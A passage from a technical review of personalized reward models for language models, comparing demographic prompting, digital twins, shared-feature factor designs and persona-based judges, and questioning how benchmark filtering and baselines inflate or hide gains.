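Across the ten datasets, traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. Traits can predict opinion well when it follows group lines, as in voting. Tweet ratings depend much more on the individual, and the last column includes each annotator's personal taste and strictness as well as noise.

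A predictor that explains little of the variance can still improve accuracy. Suppose that, in a group with equal numbers of women and men, 60% of the women and 40% of the men prefer the shorter of two responses. Gender explains only 4% of the variance in their choices, but a model that uses it will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the figures were 80% and 60%, gender would explain about 5% of the variance but would not improve accuracy, because most women and most men would prefer the shorter response.

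The regression also gives each trait one fixed effect for all texts, so it measures whether a group rates everything higher or lower on average. Such differences in strictness cancel when a person compares two responses, so they don't help a reward model predict which one the person prefers. Suppose religious annotators object more than others to jokes about God but rate everything else the same. This would change their choices, but it would appear in the regression only as slightly greater strictness overall. The share of pairwise choices that traits could explain might therefore be larger or smaller than 10%. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline because it assumes linear relationships and ignores any effect that traits have only in combination.

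*PEBS*, whose method corrects a reward model's scores for how each rater uses the scale, has the same limitation. Arnav Raj tested whether the slopes and offsets he had fitted for PRISM participants were related to age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English. After correcting for the twelve tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained statistically significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. If men and women were equally numerous, their average ratings would differ by roughly three points out of 100.

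Raj concludes that grouping people by demographics can't replace fitting each person separately. That is convincing for rating habits, which are all his slopes and offsets describe. His analysis doesn't show whether age or politics predicts which of two responses a PRISM participant prefers.

### Asking a language model to play the part

Researchers can also use demographics without training a model, by telling a language model to answer as, for example, a 40-year-old Black woman with a college degree. Hu and Collier tried this with six large models on four of their datasets. Average error on the three tasks with rating scales fell by 0.05 to 0.22 points, but most of the improvement came from models that started with large errors. GPT-4, the strongest of the six, had slightly higher error on all three.

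They then tested when this kind of prompting works, using 21 questions from the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. The better the respondents' traits predicted the answers in an ordinary regression, the better the language models did with the same traits. One of the best models captured 81% of the variance that the regression could explain. When traits explained less than 10% of the variance, as is usual for text ratings, the models often captured almost none of it.

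More recent models can make predictions worse as well as fail to improve them. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues had collected. For each text, they compared a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from a particular group of annotators. Their similarity score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they lie at opposite ends of the scale.

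With no profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap in similarity between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-trained versions. Adding a profile had little average effect on the instruction-trained models, but it moved their predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings, where profiles with two traits did more harm than profiles with one. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't find the same asymmetry in base models, and they suggest that instruction training may cause it.

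One Reddit comment in the data criticizes men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one put it in the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four ratings are too few to describe a group, but the example shows how a profile can replace a range of opinions with a single expected one.

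Adding demographic profiles to a reward model's prompt might therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged while making predictions worse for the users who were already hardest to predict.

### Two hours of questions

Richer information about a person should avoid some of these problems, because two people with the same demographics will give different accounts of their lives. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The system followed a script from the American Voices Project, a study of everyday life in the United States, and added its own follow-up questions. A language model then used each interview to answer new questions as that person would. Park and colleagues call the result a generative agent.

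Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's own consistency between the two rounds. Agents built from interviews reached 85% on this measure. They did about as well at predicting personality traits and the results of repeated psychology experiments.

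In April 2026 a revised version of the paper appeared under the title *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In it, Park and colleagues compare agents with different information about the same people. The survey agents used participants' answers to other survey questions and a personality test. The last column converts the published shares into plain accuracy, on the assumption that participants repeated 80% of their own answers:

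| What the agent knew | Accuracy as a share of the person's own consistency | Correct answers if people repeat 80% of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 74% | 59% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 66% |
| Interview | 83% | 66% |
| Interview and survey answers | 86% | 69% |

Interviews beat demographics by nine points, or about seven more correct answers per hundred questions. A structured survey did almost as well as the interviews, and using both added only three or four points. Interviews and surveys seem to contain much of the same information about a person, at least for predicting attitudes.

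As with repeated choices between responses, people's own consistency isn't a ceiling, so the agents may be further from the limit than 86% suggests.

Toubia (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, presents a public dataset for building similar agents, which marketing researchers and others call digital twins. A sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four rounds, which took 2.42 hours per person on average. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building twins from existing socio-economic surveys, gives the breakdown:

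| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Personality | 279 |
| Cognitive ability | 85 |
| Behavioral economics experiments | 48 |
| Prices and purchases | 40 |
| Economic preferences | 34 |
| Demographics | 14 |

The fourth round repeated questions from the earlier ones to measure consistency. Twins made from these data were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy participants achieved when they answered the same questions again. These figures imply that participants matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

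### Why accurate twins can miss what makes people different

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins that had read people's full Twin-2K-500 answers and found low correlations between individuals' answers and those of their twins. This is compatible with an accuracy of 88% relative to a person's own consistency. Accuracy counts how often the twin gives the right answer, including answers that nearly everyone gives, while correlation measures whether people who answer differently from others have twins that also answer differently.

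Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 80 of them say yes. Two weeks later, 80 say yes again, but some people have switched in each direction, so only 82 repeat their first answer. A twin says yes for 90 of the 100, including 74 of the 80 who originally said yes. The twin can be compared with a program that says yes for everybody:

| Prediction of the first answer | Correct | Share of people's own consistency | Correlation with people's answers |
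|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 80% | 98% | None |
| Digital twin | 78% | 95% | 0.17 |
| The person's own second answer | 82% | 100% | 0.44 |

The twin reaches 95% of people's own consistency, but the program with no information about individuals reaches 98%. The twin's correlation, however, is well under half the correlation between the same people's first and second answers.

The twin's predictions do contain some information about individuals. Of the ten people it predicts will say no, four do, which is twice the rate in the whole group. But the other six say yes, so predicting "no" for these ten is less accurate than predicting "yes". To beat the program, the twin would have to identify a group in which most people say no.

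The program that always answers yes is a baseline for a twin, as a generic reward model is for a personalized one, so the twin's gain over it matters more than the twin's accuracy. The 74% that Park and colleagues report for demographic agents is a partial baseline, since it includes answers that most Americans share as well as answers typical of a person's group. The nine points added by the interview are better evidence that an agent captures something about the individual than the 83% total.

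The choice of survey questions affects measured accuracy, as the choice of pairs does in a preference dataset. When most respondents give the same answer to most questions, a model can be highly accurate with almost no ability to tell respondents apart.

Some uses of twins don't require individual prediction. *Synthetic Personalities* accepts that every twin loses information about the person. It aims for twins that behave as a similar person could have and that resemble real people closely enough in aggregate. That may be enough for a company estimating how many customers would buy a product. A personalized reward model has to meet a stricter standard, because a user may reject a response that suits a similar person.

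Even a digital twin that predicted survey answers well would not show how well interviews predict choices between AI responses. The questions in the General Social Survey and Twin-2K-500 cover attitudes, personality and decisions, and knowing someone's view of government spending may help little in predicting whether they like bullet points. Having people compare responses directly may also be a better use of the time. At one minute per comparison, a two-hour interview takes as long as 120 pairwise judgments, nearly twice as many as the median Community Alignment annotator made.

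## Reward models with shared features and personal weights

A reward model can learn a person's preferences directly from their comparisons of responses, without a profile or an interview. Few people make enough comparisons to train a model on their choices alone, so most designs also use other raters' choices. The designs differ mainly in how much of the model raters share.

### Separate models, rater IDs and rater vectors

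The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each rater on that rater's choices alone. With enough data it can represent any taste, and other people's tastes can't distort it. But each model has to learn everything from one person, including preferences that nearly everyone shares. Training a separate model for each rater also takes a lot of compute. Barreto and colleagues note that it would be infeasible to train all two billion parameters of their reward model 500 times, once for each new person.

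Another design is to train one model for all raters and put the rater's ID in the text before the prompt. The model could learn that "rater 17" prefers short answers, but training doesn't force it to use the ID, and if it ignores the ID, it behaves like a generic model.

Li and colleagues (2024) replace the written ID with a list of numbers that training adjusts for each rater, much like the annotator vectors in jury learning. In the account that Dong and colleagues give of the method, every choice counts twice:

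total penalty = α × (penalty with the rater's own vector) + (1 − α) × (penalty with a generic vector).

The part with the generic vector trains the model to predict what raters like in general, and the part with the rater's own vector trains it to predict how each person differs. The constant α sets the balance between them. A new rater starts with the generic vector, so the model can produce sensible scores for them before it has any data from them.

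Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues (2024), estimates a new rater's vector without further training. An encoder network takes a few of the rater's choices and outputs a vector that represents their taste, along with how uncertain that estimate is. A decoder network then uses the vector to score responses. The two networks are trained together on many raters, so the encoder learns which choices reveal which tastes.

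When a person's choices reveal little about them, this method can learn a hidden variable that carries no information, because training penalizes hidden variables that stray far from a standard bell curve. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found this failure in VPL when raters gave little feedback.

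Group preference optimization (GPO), by Zhao, Dang and Grover, trains a small extra network to predict a group's or rater's choices from other choices they made. Each round of training uses choices from one group or rater. After many rounds, the network can do the same for people who weren't in its training data. Its input is numerical summaries of the examples instead of their full text, so it can process long examples with little compute.

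### The factor design

Barreto and colleagues propose a design in which raters share nearly everything, and each person has only a short list of weights. The score that person h gives to response y is

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y) = w_h1 φ_1(x, y) + w_h2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y).

Here φ is a network that maps the prompt and response to d scores, called features, instead of one. The features are the same for everybody, and the weights w_h represent how much person h likes or dislikes each one. Some simulated raters use the same kind of formula with features that researchers choose, but this model has to learn its features from people's choices.

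Suppose the network has learned two features, detail and warmth. Dan likes detail and Eva dislikes it, and both like a little warmth:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Dan's score (1 × detail + 0.5 × warmth) | Eva's score (−1 × detail + 0.5 × warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into predictions. Dan picks A with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, and Eva picks A with probability σ(−2.5), or 8%. A generic model has only one weight for detail. If half the raters are like Dan and half are like Eva, that weight ends up near zero, and the model predicts that everyone will pick B because it is warmer. The generic model is right about 55% of the time on this pair, while a model with personal weights is right 87% of the time.

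Training adjusts the features and the raters' weights together, using everyone's choices. For a new rater, the features stay fixed and the model learns only that person's weights, w. If Δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the predicted probability of the choice is σ(w · Δ). Finding w is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with d unknowns instead of billions. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

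The table follows three of Dan's choices. The weights start at zero, and after each choice the model adds Δ × (1 − the probability it had given that choice):

| Dan's choice | Δ detail | Δ warmth | Probability the model gave it | Weights afterwards (detail, warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −1 | 50% | 1.00, −0.50 |
| C over D | 0 | 1 | 38% | 1.00, 0.12 |
| E over F | 0 | 1 | 53% | 1.00, 0.59 |

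After the first choice, the model wrongly gives Dan a negative weight on warmth, because the more detailed response he chose was also the colder one. Two more choices, between equally detailed responses, correct the error.

A real optimizer goes through the choices many times. Because a single set of weights can explain all three of Dan's choices, the prediction loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the model becomes almost certain about Dan on very little evidence. Shrinkage prevents this. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), adds a penalty on large weights that pulls each person's weights towards zero. Eldagla and colleagues write each person's weights as the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and penalize the deviation. Their method treats a new rater who has given little data as a typical rater, whereas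 a pull towards zero treats the same person as having no preferences.

The number of features controls how much raters share. If there are as many features as raters, each rater can have their own feature, and the design amounts to a set of separate models. With too few features, the model can't represent all the tastes in the data.

Different features can explain the same choices equally well, so the learned features are not necessarily the things people care about. For example, if Dan's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, the features could be changed to "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, without changing any of his scores. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret combined scoring rules, which don't depend on this arbitrary choice. For real raters they interpret only the rule that the whole population shares, and for simulated raters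 they also interpret each person's own. Shenfeld and colleagues asked a language model to name the main patterns in their learned features, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" that resembled traits they had built into their simulated raters. With real raters, there would be no list of true traits to check the labels against.

### Three versions of the same idea

Three groups proposed the factor design at about the same time. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model (RFM), Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF:

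| | RFM | LoRe | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | Any sign | Zero or positive, adding up to 1 | Any sign, pulled towards zero |
| Features | Language model trained on the choices | New directions in a fixed reward model's internal representation | Language model trained on the choices, from a special starting point |
| Pairs a new rater judges | Random | No special selection | Selected to be informative |

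LoRe's restriction on the weights means that with a single feature, everyone's weight has to be exactly 1. If that feature is detail, LoRe gives Dan and Eva the same scores, although he wants more detail and she wants less. To represent both people, LoRe needs another feature that reverses the first, such as brevity, so that Dan can put most of his weight on detail and Eva can put most of hers on brevity.

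Eldagla and colleagues showed this with 60 simulated raters who had opposed tastes. With one feature, LoRe was right 50.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a model whose weights could have either sign was right 89.0% of the time. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%. One extra feature generally makes up for the sign restriction, so the restriction should matter little in a model with eight or ten. LoRe's disappointing results on real raters, measured after Eldagla and colleagues corrected the faulty data files, need another explanation.

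PReF differs in how it starts training. The model multiplies features by weights, so training can settle on a poor combination of the two. Shenfeld and colleagues build a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, and record which response each rater chose. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method for summarizing a table with a few patterns, to set starting values for both the features and the weights. When they started from random values instead, results varied much more between training runs.

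The table is useful only if many raters have judged the same pairs. No two PRISM participants did, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models simulate human users and label PRISM's pairs, which gave 50 judgments per prompt. Their PRISM results therefore describe simulated raters, not PRISM's participants.

PReF also selects the pairs that a new rater sees. Dan's choice of A over B gives some evidence of how he trades two points of detail against one point of warmth, but none about how he would choose if one response had more of both. In the most informative next pair, one response would have one more point of detail and two more points of warmth than the other, and PReF generates two responses that differ in roughly this way. In simulations, 15 pairs selected like this were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

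None of the three versions can easily represent a preference for the middle of a scale. If length is the only feature, a positive weight always favors longer answers and a negative weight always favors shorter ones. PAL, a method from another group, represents each person as a point in a space of responses and gives higher scores to responses nearer that point, so it can represent someone who likes medium-length answers best. A factor model needs an extra feature, such as closeness to medium length, to do the same.

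### Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and pairs of AI responses, using 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. They replaced the dataset's labels with the choices of simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable traits, such as the response's length, its proportion of adverbs or how many of its words also appeared in the prompt, which allows 8,192 different raters. A rater always chose the response with the higher total across these traits. The model didn't receive the 13 traits and had to learn its own features.

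In the main comparison, 60 raters supplied the training choices. Each rater had a 70% chance of liking any given trait, so they had some taste in common but often disagreed. The researchers then measured accuracy on 500 unseen raters, each of whom had given ten adaptation judgments:

| Model | Accuracy on unseen raters |
|---|---|
| Generic model | 62.6% |
| Generic model with its last layer refitted for each person | 62.9% |
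| Small shared network trained together with the personal weights, 3 layers | 55.4% |
| The same, 5 layers | 52.4% |
| RFM with 32 features | 70.5% |

Two large language models that saw the ten choices in their prompts did no better than chance.

Barreto and colleagues conclude from the second row that features learned without rater IDs can't capture how people differ. That may be right, but the models also differed in how many weights they had for each person. The refitted layer had 1,024 and the RFM had 32, and ten judgments are very few for fitting 1,024 weights. A generic model limited to 32 features would have been a fairer test.

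The RFM's accuracy rose with the number of training raters. When the researchers made the raters disagree more, the generic model's accuracy fell, while the RFM's barely dropped if it had at least 32 features. The RFM was also better at choosing among new responses. Two language models wrote 40 answers to each prompt, the RFM and the generic model each chose the one it scored highest, and the simulated raters more often preferred the RFM's choice.

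These raters suit the factor model unusually well because their scores are weighted sums of a few shared features, as the model assumes, and their preferences never change. The experiment shows that the method can recover such preferences from few choices without knowing the features, but it can't show whether people's preferences have this form.

In another experiment, existing reward models served as the raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Barreto and colleagues trained on all but one rater, adapted to the remaining one with 50 judgments, and repeated this for each rater. The RFM matched or beat the generic model in most cases. But the researchers first removed every pair on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority. With eight raters, that leaves only pairs that split five to three or four to four, so even always predicting the majority's choice would be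 right at most 62.5% of the time. Chatbot users would also make many choices on which nearly everybody agrees, and personalization can't help with those.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that the RFM's advantage would be greater with the real people behind these reward models, because a reward model averages out some of their differences. But real people answer inconsistently, which reduces the possible gain.

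### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the same data, although none of the eight uses the factor design. Apart from the existing reward model, which had no training on these raters, the methods start from the language model Llama 2 7B or use it to read the choices. The table shows accuracy with the largest amount of training data, which was several thousand choices per rater on average:

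| Method | P-SOUPS (6 simulated raters) | PersonalLLM (8 simulated raters) | TL;DR (5 real raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Generic model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Rater ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate model for each rater | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues' rater vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
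| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The methods differ most on P-SOUPS, where the raters disagree about nearly everything. Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36% between methods, which matches the gap there between Li and colleagues' vectors (86%) and a rater ID in the prompt (50%). The ID is enough to tell the six raters apart, so the model could have represented their separate preferences but did not learn them in training.

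Li and colleagues' method beat separate models by two to six points, which Dong and colleagues attribute to learning from other raters. This advantage depends on having enough data. On P-SOUPS, with only 1,000 training samples, separate models beat the method by 19 points.

Sharing can also make predictions worse for people with unusual tastes. One simulated rater in PersonalLLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The generic model predicted this rater's preferences correctly 35% of the time. Li and colleagues' method, which had the best average accuracy, reached 57%, while a separate model trained only on this rater's data reached 71%. GPO reached 81% for the same rater but fell below 50% for two others.

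VPL's accuracy matches the generic model's to the percentage point for each of the eight PersonalLLM raters. This could be a copying error in the published figures. It would also happen if VPL's hidden variable had stopped carrying information, the failure that Lee and colleagues describe.

GPO adapted best to new raters. On PersonalLLM, it reached 83% with 30 choices from a new rater, compared with 74% for the generic model. Copying the model of the most similar existing rater barely improved on the generic model.

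On TL;DR, the only dataset with real raters, separate models did slightly worse than the generic one, and most methods scored within a few points of each other. Li and colleagues' method beat the generic model by four points, but changing the starting model can make a larger difference. In a further experiment that started from an existing reward model, the rater-ID design scored 66% on the same five raters, five points higher than in the main comparison. The other 14 of the study's 19 raters were artificial, and the five real ones provide little evidence that any method learned individual taste.

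### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also measured whether adapting a reward model to individual raters damages its general judgment. They started with an existing reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard test in which one response to each prompt is known to be better. They then trained it further on each of the three datasets and ran the test again:

| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
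|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| TL;DR, generic model | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, generic model | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS, generic model | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |

They call the losses a "personalization tax" of up to 20%. But the generic model lost more than the separate models in every comparison. On P-SOUPS, it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, while the separate models lost 10 and 7. The generic model had no information about who was judging, so personalization can't have caused its losses.

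The training data is a more likely cause, because the raters in P-SOUPS contradict one another on almost every pair. A generic model trained on those choices gets nearly random labels and may lose earlier training as a result. Each separate model gets consistent labels, which may explain why it loses less of its earlier training.

Adapting a good reward model to people's tastes in style can make it worse at recognizing unsafe answers, even if a generic model trained on the same data would be worse still.

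With the factor design, a developer could add fixed features for safety or factual accuracy as a possible safeguard. Barreto and colleagues mention this as an advantage but don't test it. They also argue that a personalized reward model can do limited harm if it only chooses among responses from a well-behaved chatbot. That protection is weaker if the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot.

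### The few tests with real people

In an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, 28 volunteers each chose the better of two answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights on features that the model had learned from 84 simulated raters. In the remaining 15 comparisons, the volunteer chose between an answer from the language model GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

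This is one of the few direct tests of whether people like the results, but the comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from adapting to each person. If most volunteers preferred, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o writes by default, a version adapted to any one of them would have pleased most of the others. An other-person control, in which volunteers also saw answers adapted to somebody else, could have tested this.

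Lee and colleagues compared several of the designs with a generic model, starting them all from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Their own method, VRF, is a factor model that represents each rater as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a fixed list of weights. The distribution is wide when the rater has made few choices or has varied tastes. VRF makes less confident predictions when a rater's weights are spread over features that disagree. For example, suppose a rater puts equal weight on two features, one favoring a response by 3 points and the other disfavoring it by 1. The average is 1 point in favor, which the ordinary formula turns into a probability of 73% and VRF lowers to 65%.

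On the most varied simulated raters from PersonalLLM, most of the earlier methods did worse than the generic model:

| Method | Seen raters | Unseen raters |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF gained four points for seen raters and lost more than nine for unseen ones. It had adapted well to new raters in Shenfeld and colleagues' own tests, which used language models as both raters and judges. After ten choices from a new rater, the judge preferred PReF's answers to unpersonalized ones 83% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL. The methods' rankings evidently depend on the simulated raters and the starting model, and each group's method came out ahead in that group's tests.

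Differences between methods were much smaller for real raters. On PRISM, the generic model was right 60.1% of the time, VPL 59.2%, LoRe 60.0%, PAL 60.8% and VRF 61.8%. VRF's gain over the generic model was 1.7 points on PRISM and about two on TL;DR. However, VRF also changes the training formula for all raters. When Lee and colleagues restored the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the generic model. The new formula therefore made a difference of 3.6 points, more than VRF's whole gain, and a generic model trained with a similarly cautious formula might have improved too.

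## Reward models that read a person's past choices as text

The factor design stores a person's taste as a short list of weights. A language model can instead work directly from the person's choices, because their prompts and the responses they picked and turned down are all text. It can also write a description of the person's taste, which the person could then read and correct.

Simply putting a few past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing in tests by Barreto and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues. Newer methods add several steps between reading the choices and judging a new pair.

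### How SynthesizeMe writes a persona

Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe for people with few recorded choices, often between 5 and 15. The method orders a person's conversations by date. It learns from the first half, checks its guesses on the next fifth, and leaves the last 30% for the test. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a past prompt and its two responses, without being told which one the person picked. It speculates about what the person might like and predicts the choice. The method keeps the explanation if the prediction is right and discards it otherwise. It tries ten random subsets of the past choices and keeps the set of explanations that gives the most correct predictions on the checking data.
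2. The model condenses the surviving explanations into a persona, which is a short description of the person's tastes.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through the past choices ten more times. The method keeps the set of worked examples that does best on the checking data.

A language model acting as judge then reads the persona, the examples and a new pair of responses, and predicts which one the person will prefer.

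The checks address preference attribution, because a person's later choices can show which explanation of an earlier choice is right. But an explanation that has nothing to do with the person still predicts a choice correctly about half the time. The median Arena rater has seven pairs, which leaves only one or two for checking, too few to rank ten sets of explanations.

The persona also adds less than the examples do. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, examples alone gave 62.0% accuracy on Arena, the same as examples and persona together. On PRISM, examples alone did slightly better than the two together (57.8% against 57.0%). The persona alone reached 53.7% on Arena, below the 56.7% of a judge with no information about the rater. Personas helped an 8-billion-parameter model more after Ryan and colleagues gave it persona-writing instructions tuned on the larger model. Its accuracy on Arena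 then rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with the persona alone.

Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas describe the right people. PRISM participants had written instructions for an ideal AI system, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched them. Personas written by the 70B model matched the participant's own instructions 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen participant's instructions 46% to 47% of the time. This suggests that most of what a persona contains would also fit many other people.

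### What PersonalRewardBench leaves out

Ryan and colleagues tested these methods on PersonalRewardBench, which they filtered from Chatbot Arena and PRISM in three steps:

| Pairs that remain after each step | Arena pairs (raters) | PRISM pairs (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| The rater has at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| A language model judges the pair personalizable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
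| Five language models don't all agree on the better response | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

In the second step, GPT-4o-mini followed guidelines that came down to one question: "Could two completely reasonable people disagree on which of these responses is better?" It removed requests to sort numbers, for example. Its decisions matched the researchers' hand labels on 83% of test examples.

In the third step, five language models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped every pair on which all five agreed. This was meant to remove pairs where one response was nonsense, along with careless or mischievous votes. For PRISM, they also dropped pairs whose two responses the participant had rated within ten points of each other.

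This kind of filtering can make a gain from personalization look larger even when the raters haven't changed. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, raters split 70/30 on 40 of them, and the room for personalization was 9.6 points. If a filter removes 45 of the 60 agreed pairs and 5 of the split ones, split pairs make up 70% of the remaining data. This raises the room for personalization to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 16.8 points and lowers the best generic model's accuracy from 80.4% to 73.2%.

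The filter can also have the opposite effect. Language models may disagree about a pair because the two responses are about equally good, and people contradict themselves more often on such pairs. If raters followed their settled preference only 70% of the time on the remaining pairs, the room for improvement would be 8.4 points.

A gain on the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the gain in ordinary use. The last two filters kept 13% of the Arena pairs from raters with at least five pairs, and 32% of the PRISM pairs. If knowing the rater added nothing on the discarded pairs, a five-point gain on the benchmark would average out to about 0.7 points across all these raters' pairs on Arena and 1.6 on PRISM. The true gains are probably somewhat higher, because individual taste may have affected some choices in the discarded pairs.

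The third filter also puts language-model judges at a disadvantage because it removes the pairs that language models find easiest. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five models used to choose which pairs to remove, so part of its low accuracy as a judge on Arena (56.7%) comes from the way the benchmark was built. Outperforming such a judge is therefore a weak test of personalization.

### A generic model trained on the same data

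Ryan and colleagues included a stronger baseline, a generic reward model that they fine-tuned on people's choices from the two datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the rater | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
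| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 | 57.0 ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 58.1 ± 4.1 | 56.5 ± 1.2 | 55.7 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | – | 58.2 ± 1.8 | – |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | – | 54.2 ± 1.7 | – |
| Generic fine-tuned model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
| Generic model with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.7 |

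SynthesizeMe improved the judge by five to eight points on Arena, but the generic fine-tuned model still beat the improved judge by seven to ten. Adding personas and examples to the fine-tuned model made almost no difference, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these changes fall within the confidence intervals. They recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges that haven't been fine-tuned.

The Arena intervals are wide because the test has only 89 raters. The percentages for the fine-tuned models are consistent with a test of 284 pairs, about three per rater. With 284 pairs, the 70B model would have been right on 203 without SynthesizeMe and 205 with it. The judges' percentages fit 568 answers, which suggests the researchers counted each pair twice, once in each order. If so, the judges' intervals are too narrow, because the two answers about a pair are not independent.

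GPO, VPL and PAL may do worse than the generic model partly because they were trained on less data. The generic model needs no rater history, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, about 23,000 Arena pairs and 43,500 PRISM pairs. The three personalized models need several choices from each rater and were apparently trained on the much smaller filtered sets. The personalized models' results are therefore weak evidence against personalization, just as the judges' improvement is weak evidence for it.

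Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the fine-tuned model without any extra training. It correctly predicted the rater's choice on 68.1% of Arena pairs with no information about the rater, and on 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google tuned the model on the public Arena data.

### How P-GenRM scores a response

SynthesizeMe gives each person one persona, whatever they ask about. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, point out that the same person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat. Their model, developed at Alibaba, writes a new analysis for every prompt. It reads three of the person's past choices and describes what the person seems to want in this situation. It then turns the description into weighted criteria, scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and adds up the weighted scores.

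For a PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the weights included 30% for helpfulness, 20% for factual accuracy and 10% for creativity. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the weight for factual accuracy rose to 25%, creativity was no longer a criterion, and a new criterion, philosophical engagement, had a weight of 15%.

Training has three stages:

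1. OpenAI's o3 model writes analyses based on people's past choices and on what they have said they want. The researchers filter these analyses and train a Llama model to write similar ones.
2. The Llama model sees only past choices and has to infer what the person wants. It earns one point for scoring the person's chosen response higher. A language model awards up to half a point more if the analysis covers what the person had said they wanted. Where the person hadn't said, a language model supplies plausible wishes.
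3. The share of difficult pairs gradually rises, and the model earns points only for predicting the choice.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on Arena pairs was 56.4% before training, 66.8% after the first stage, 71.1% after the second and 72.7% after the third. On PRISM, its accuracy at the same points was 52.0%, 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3%.

### Borrowing from similar people

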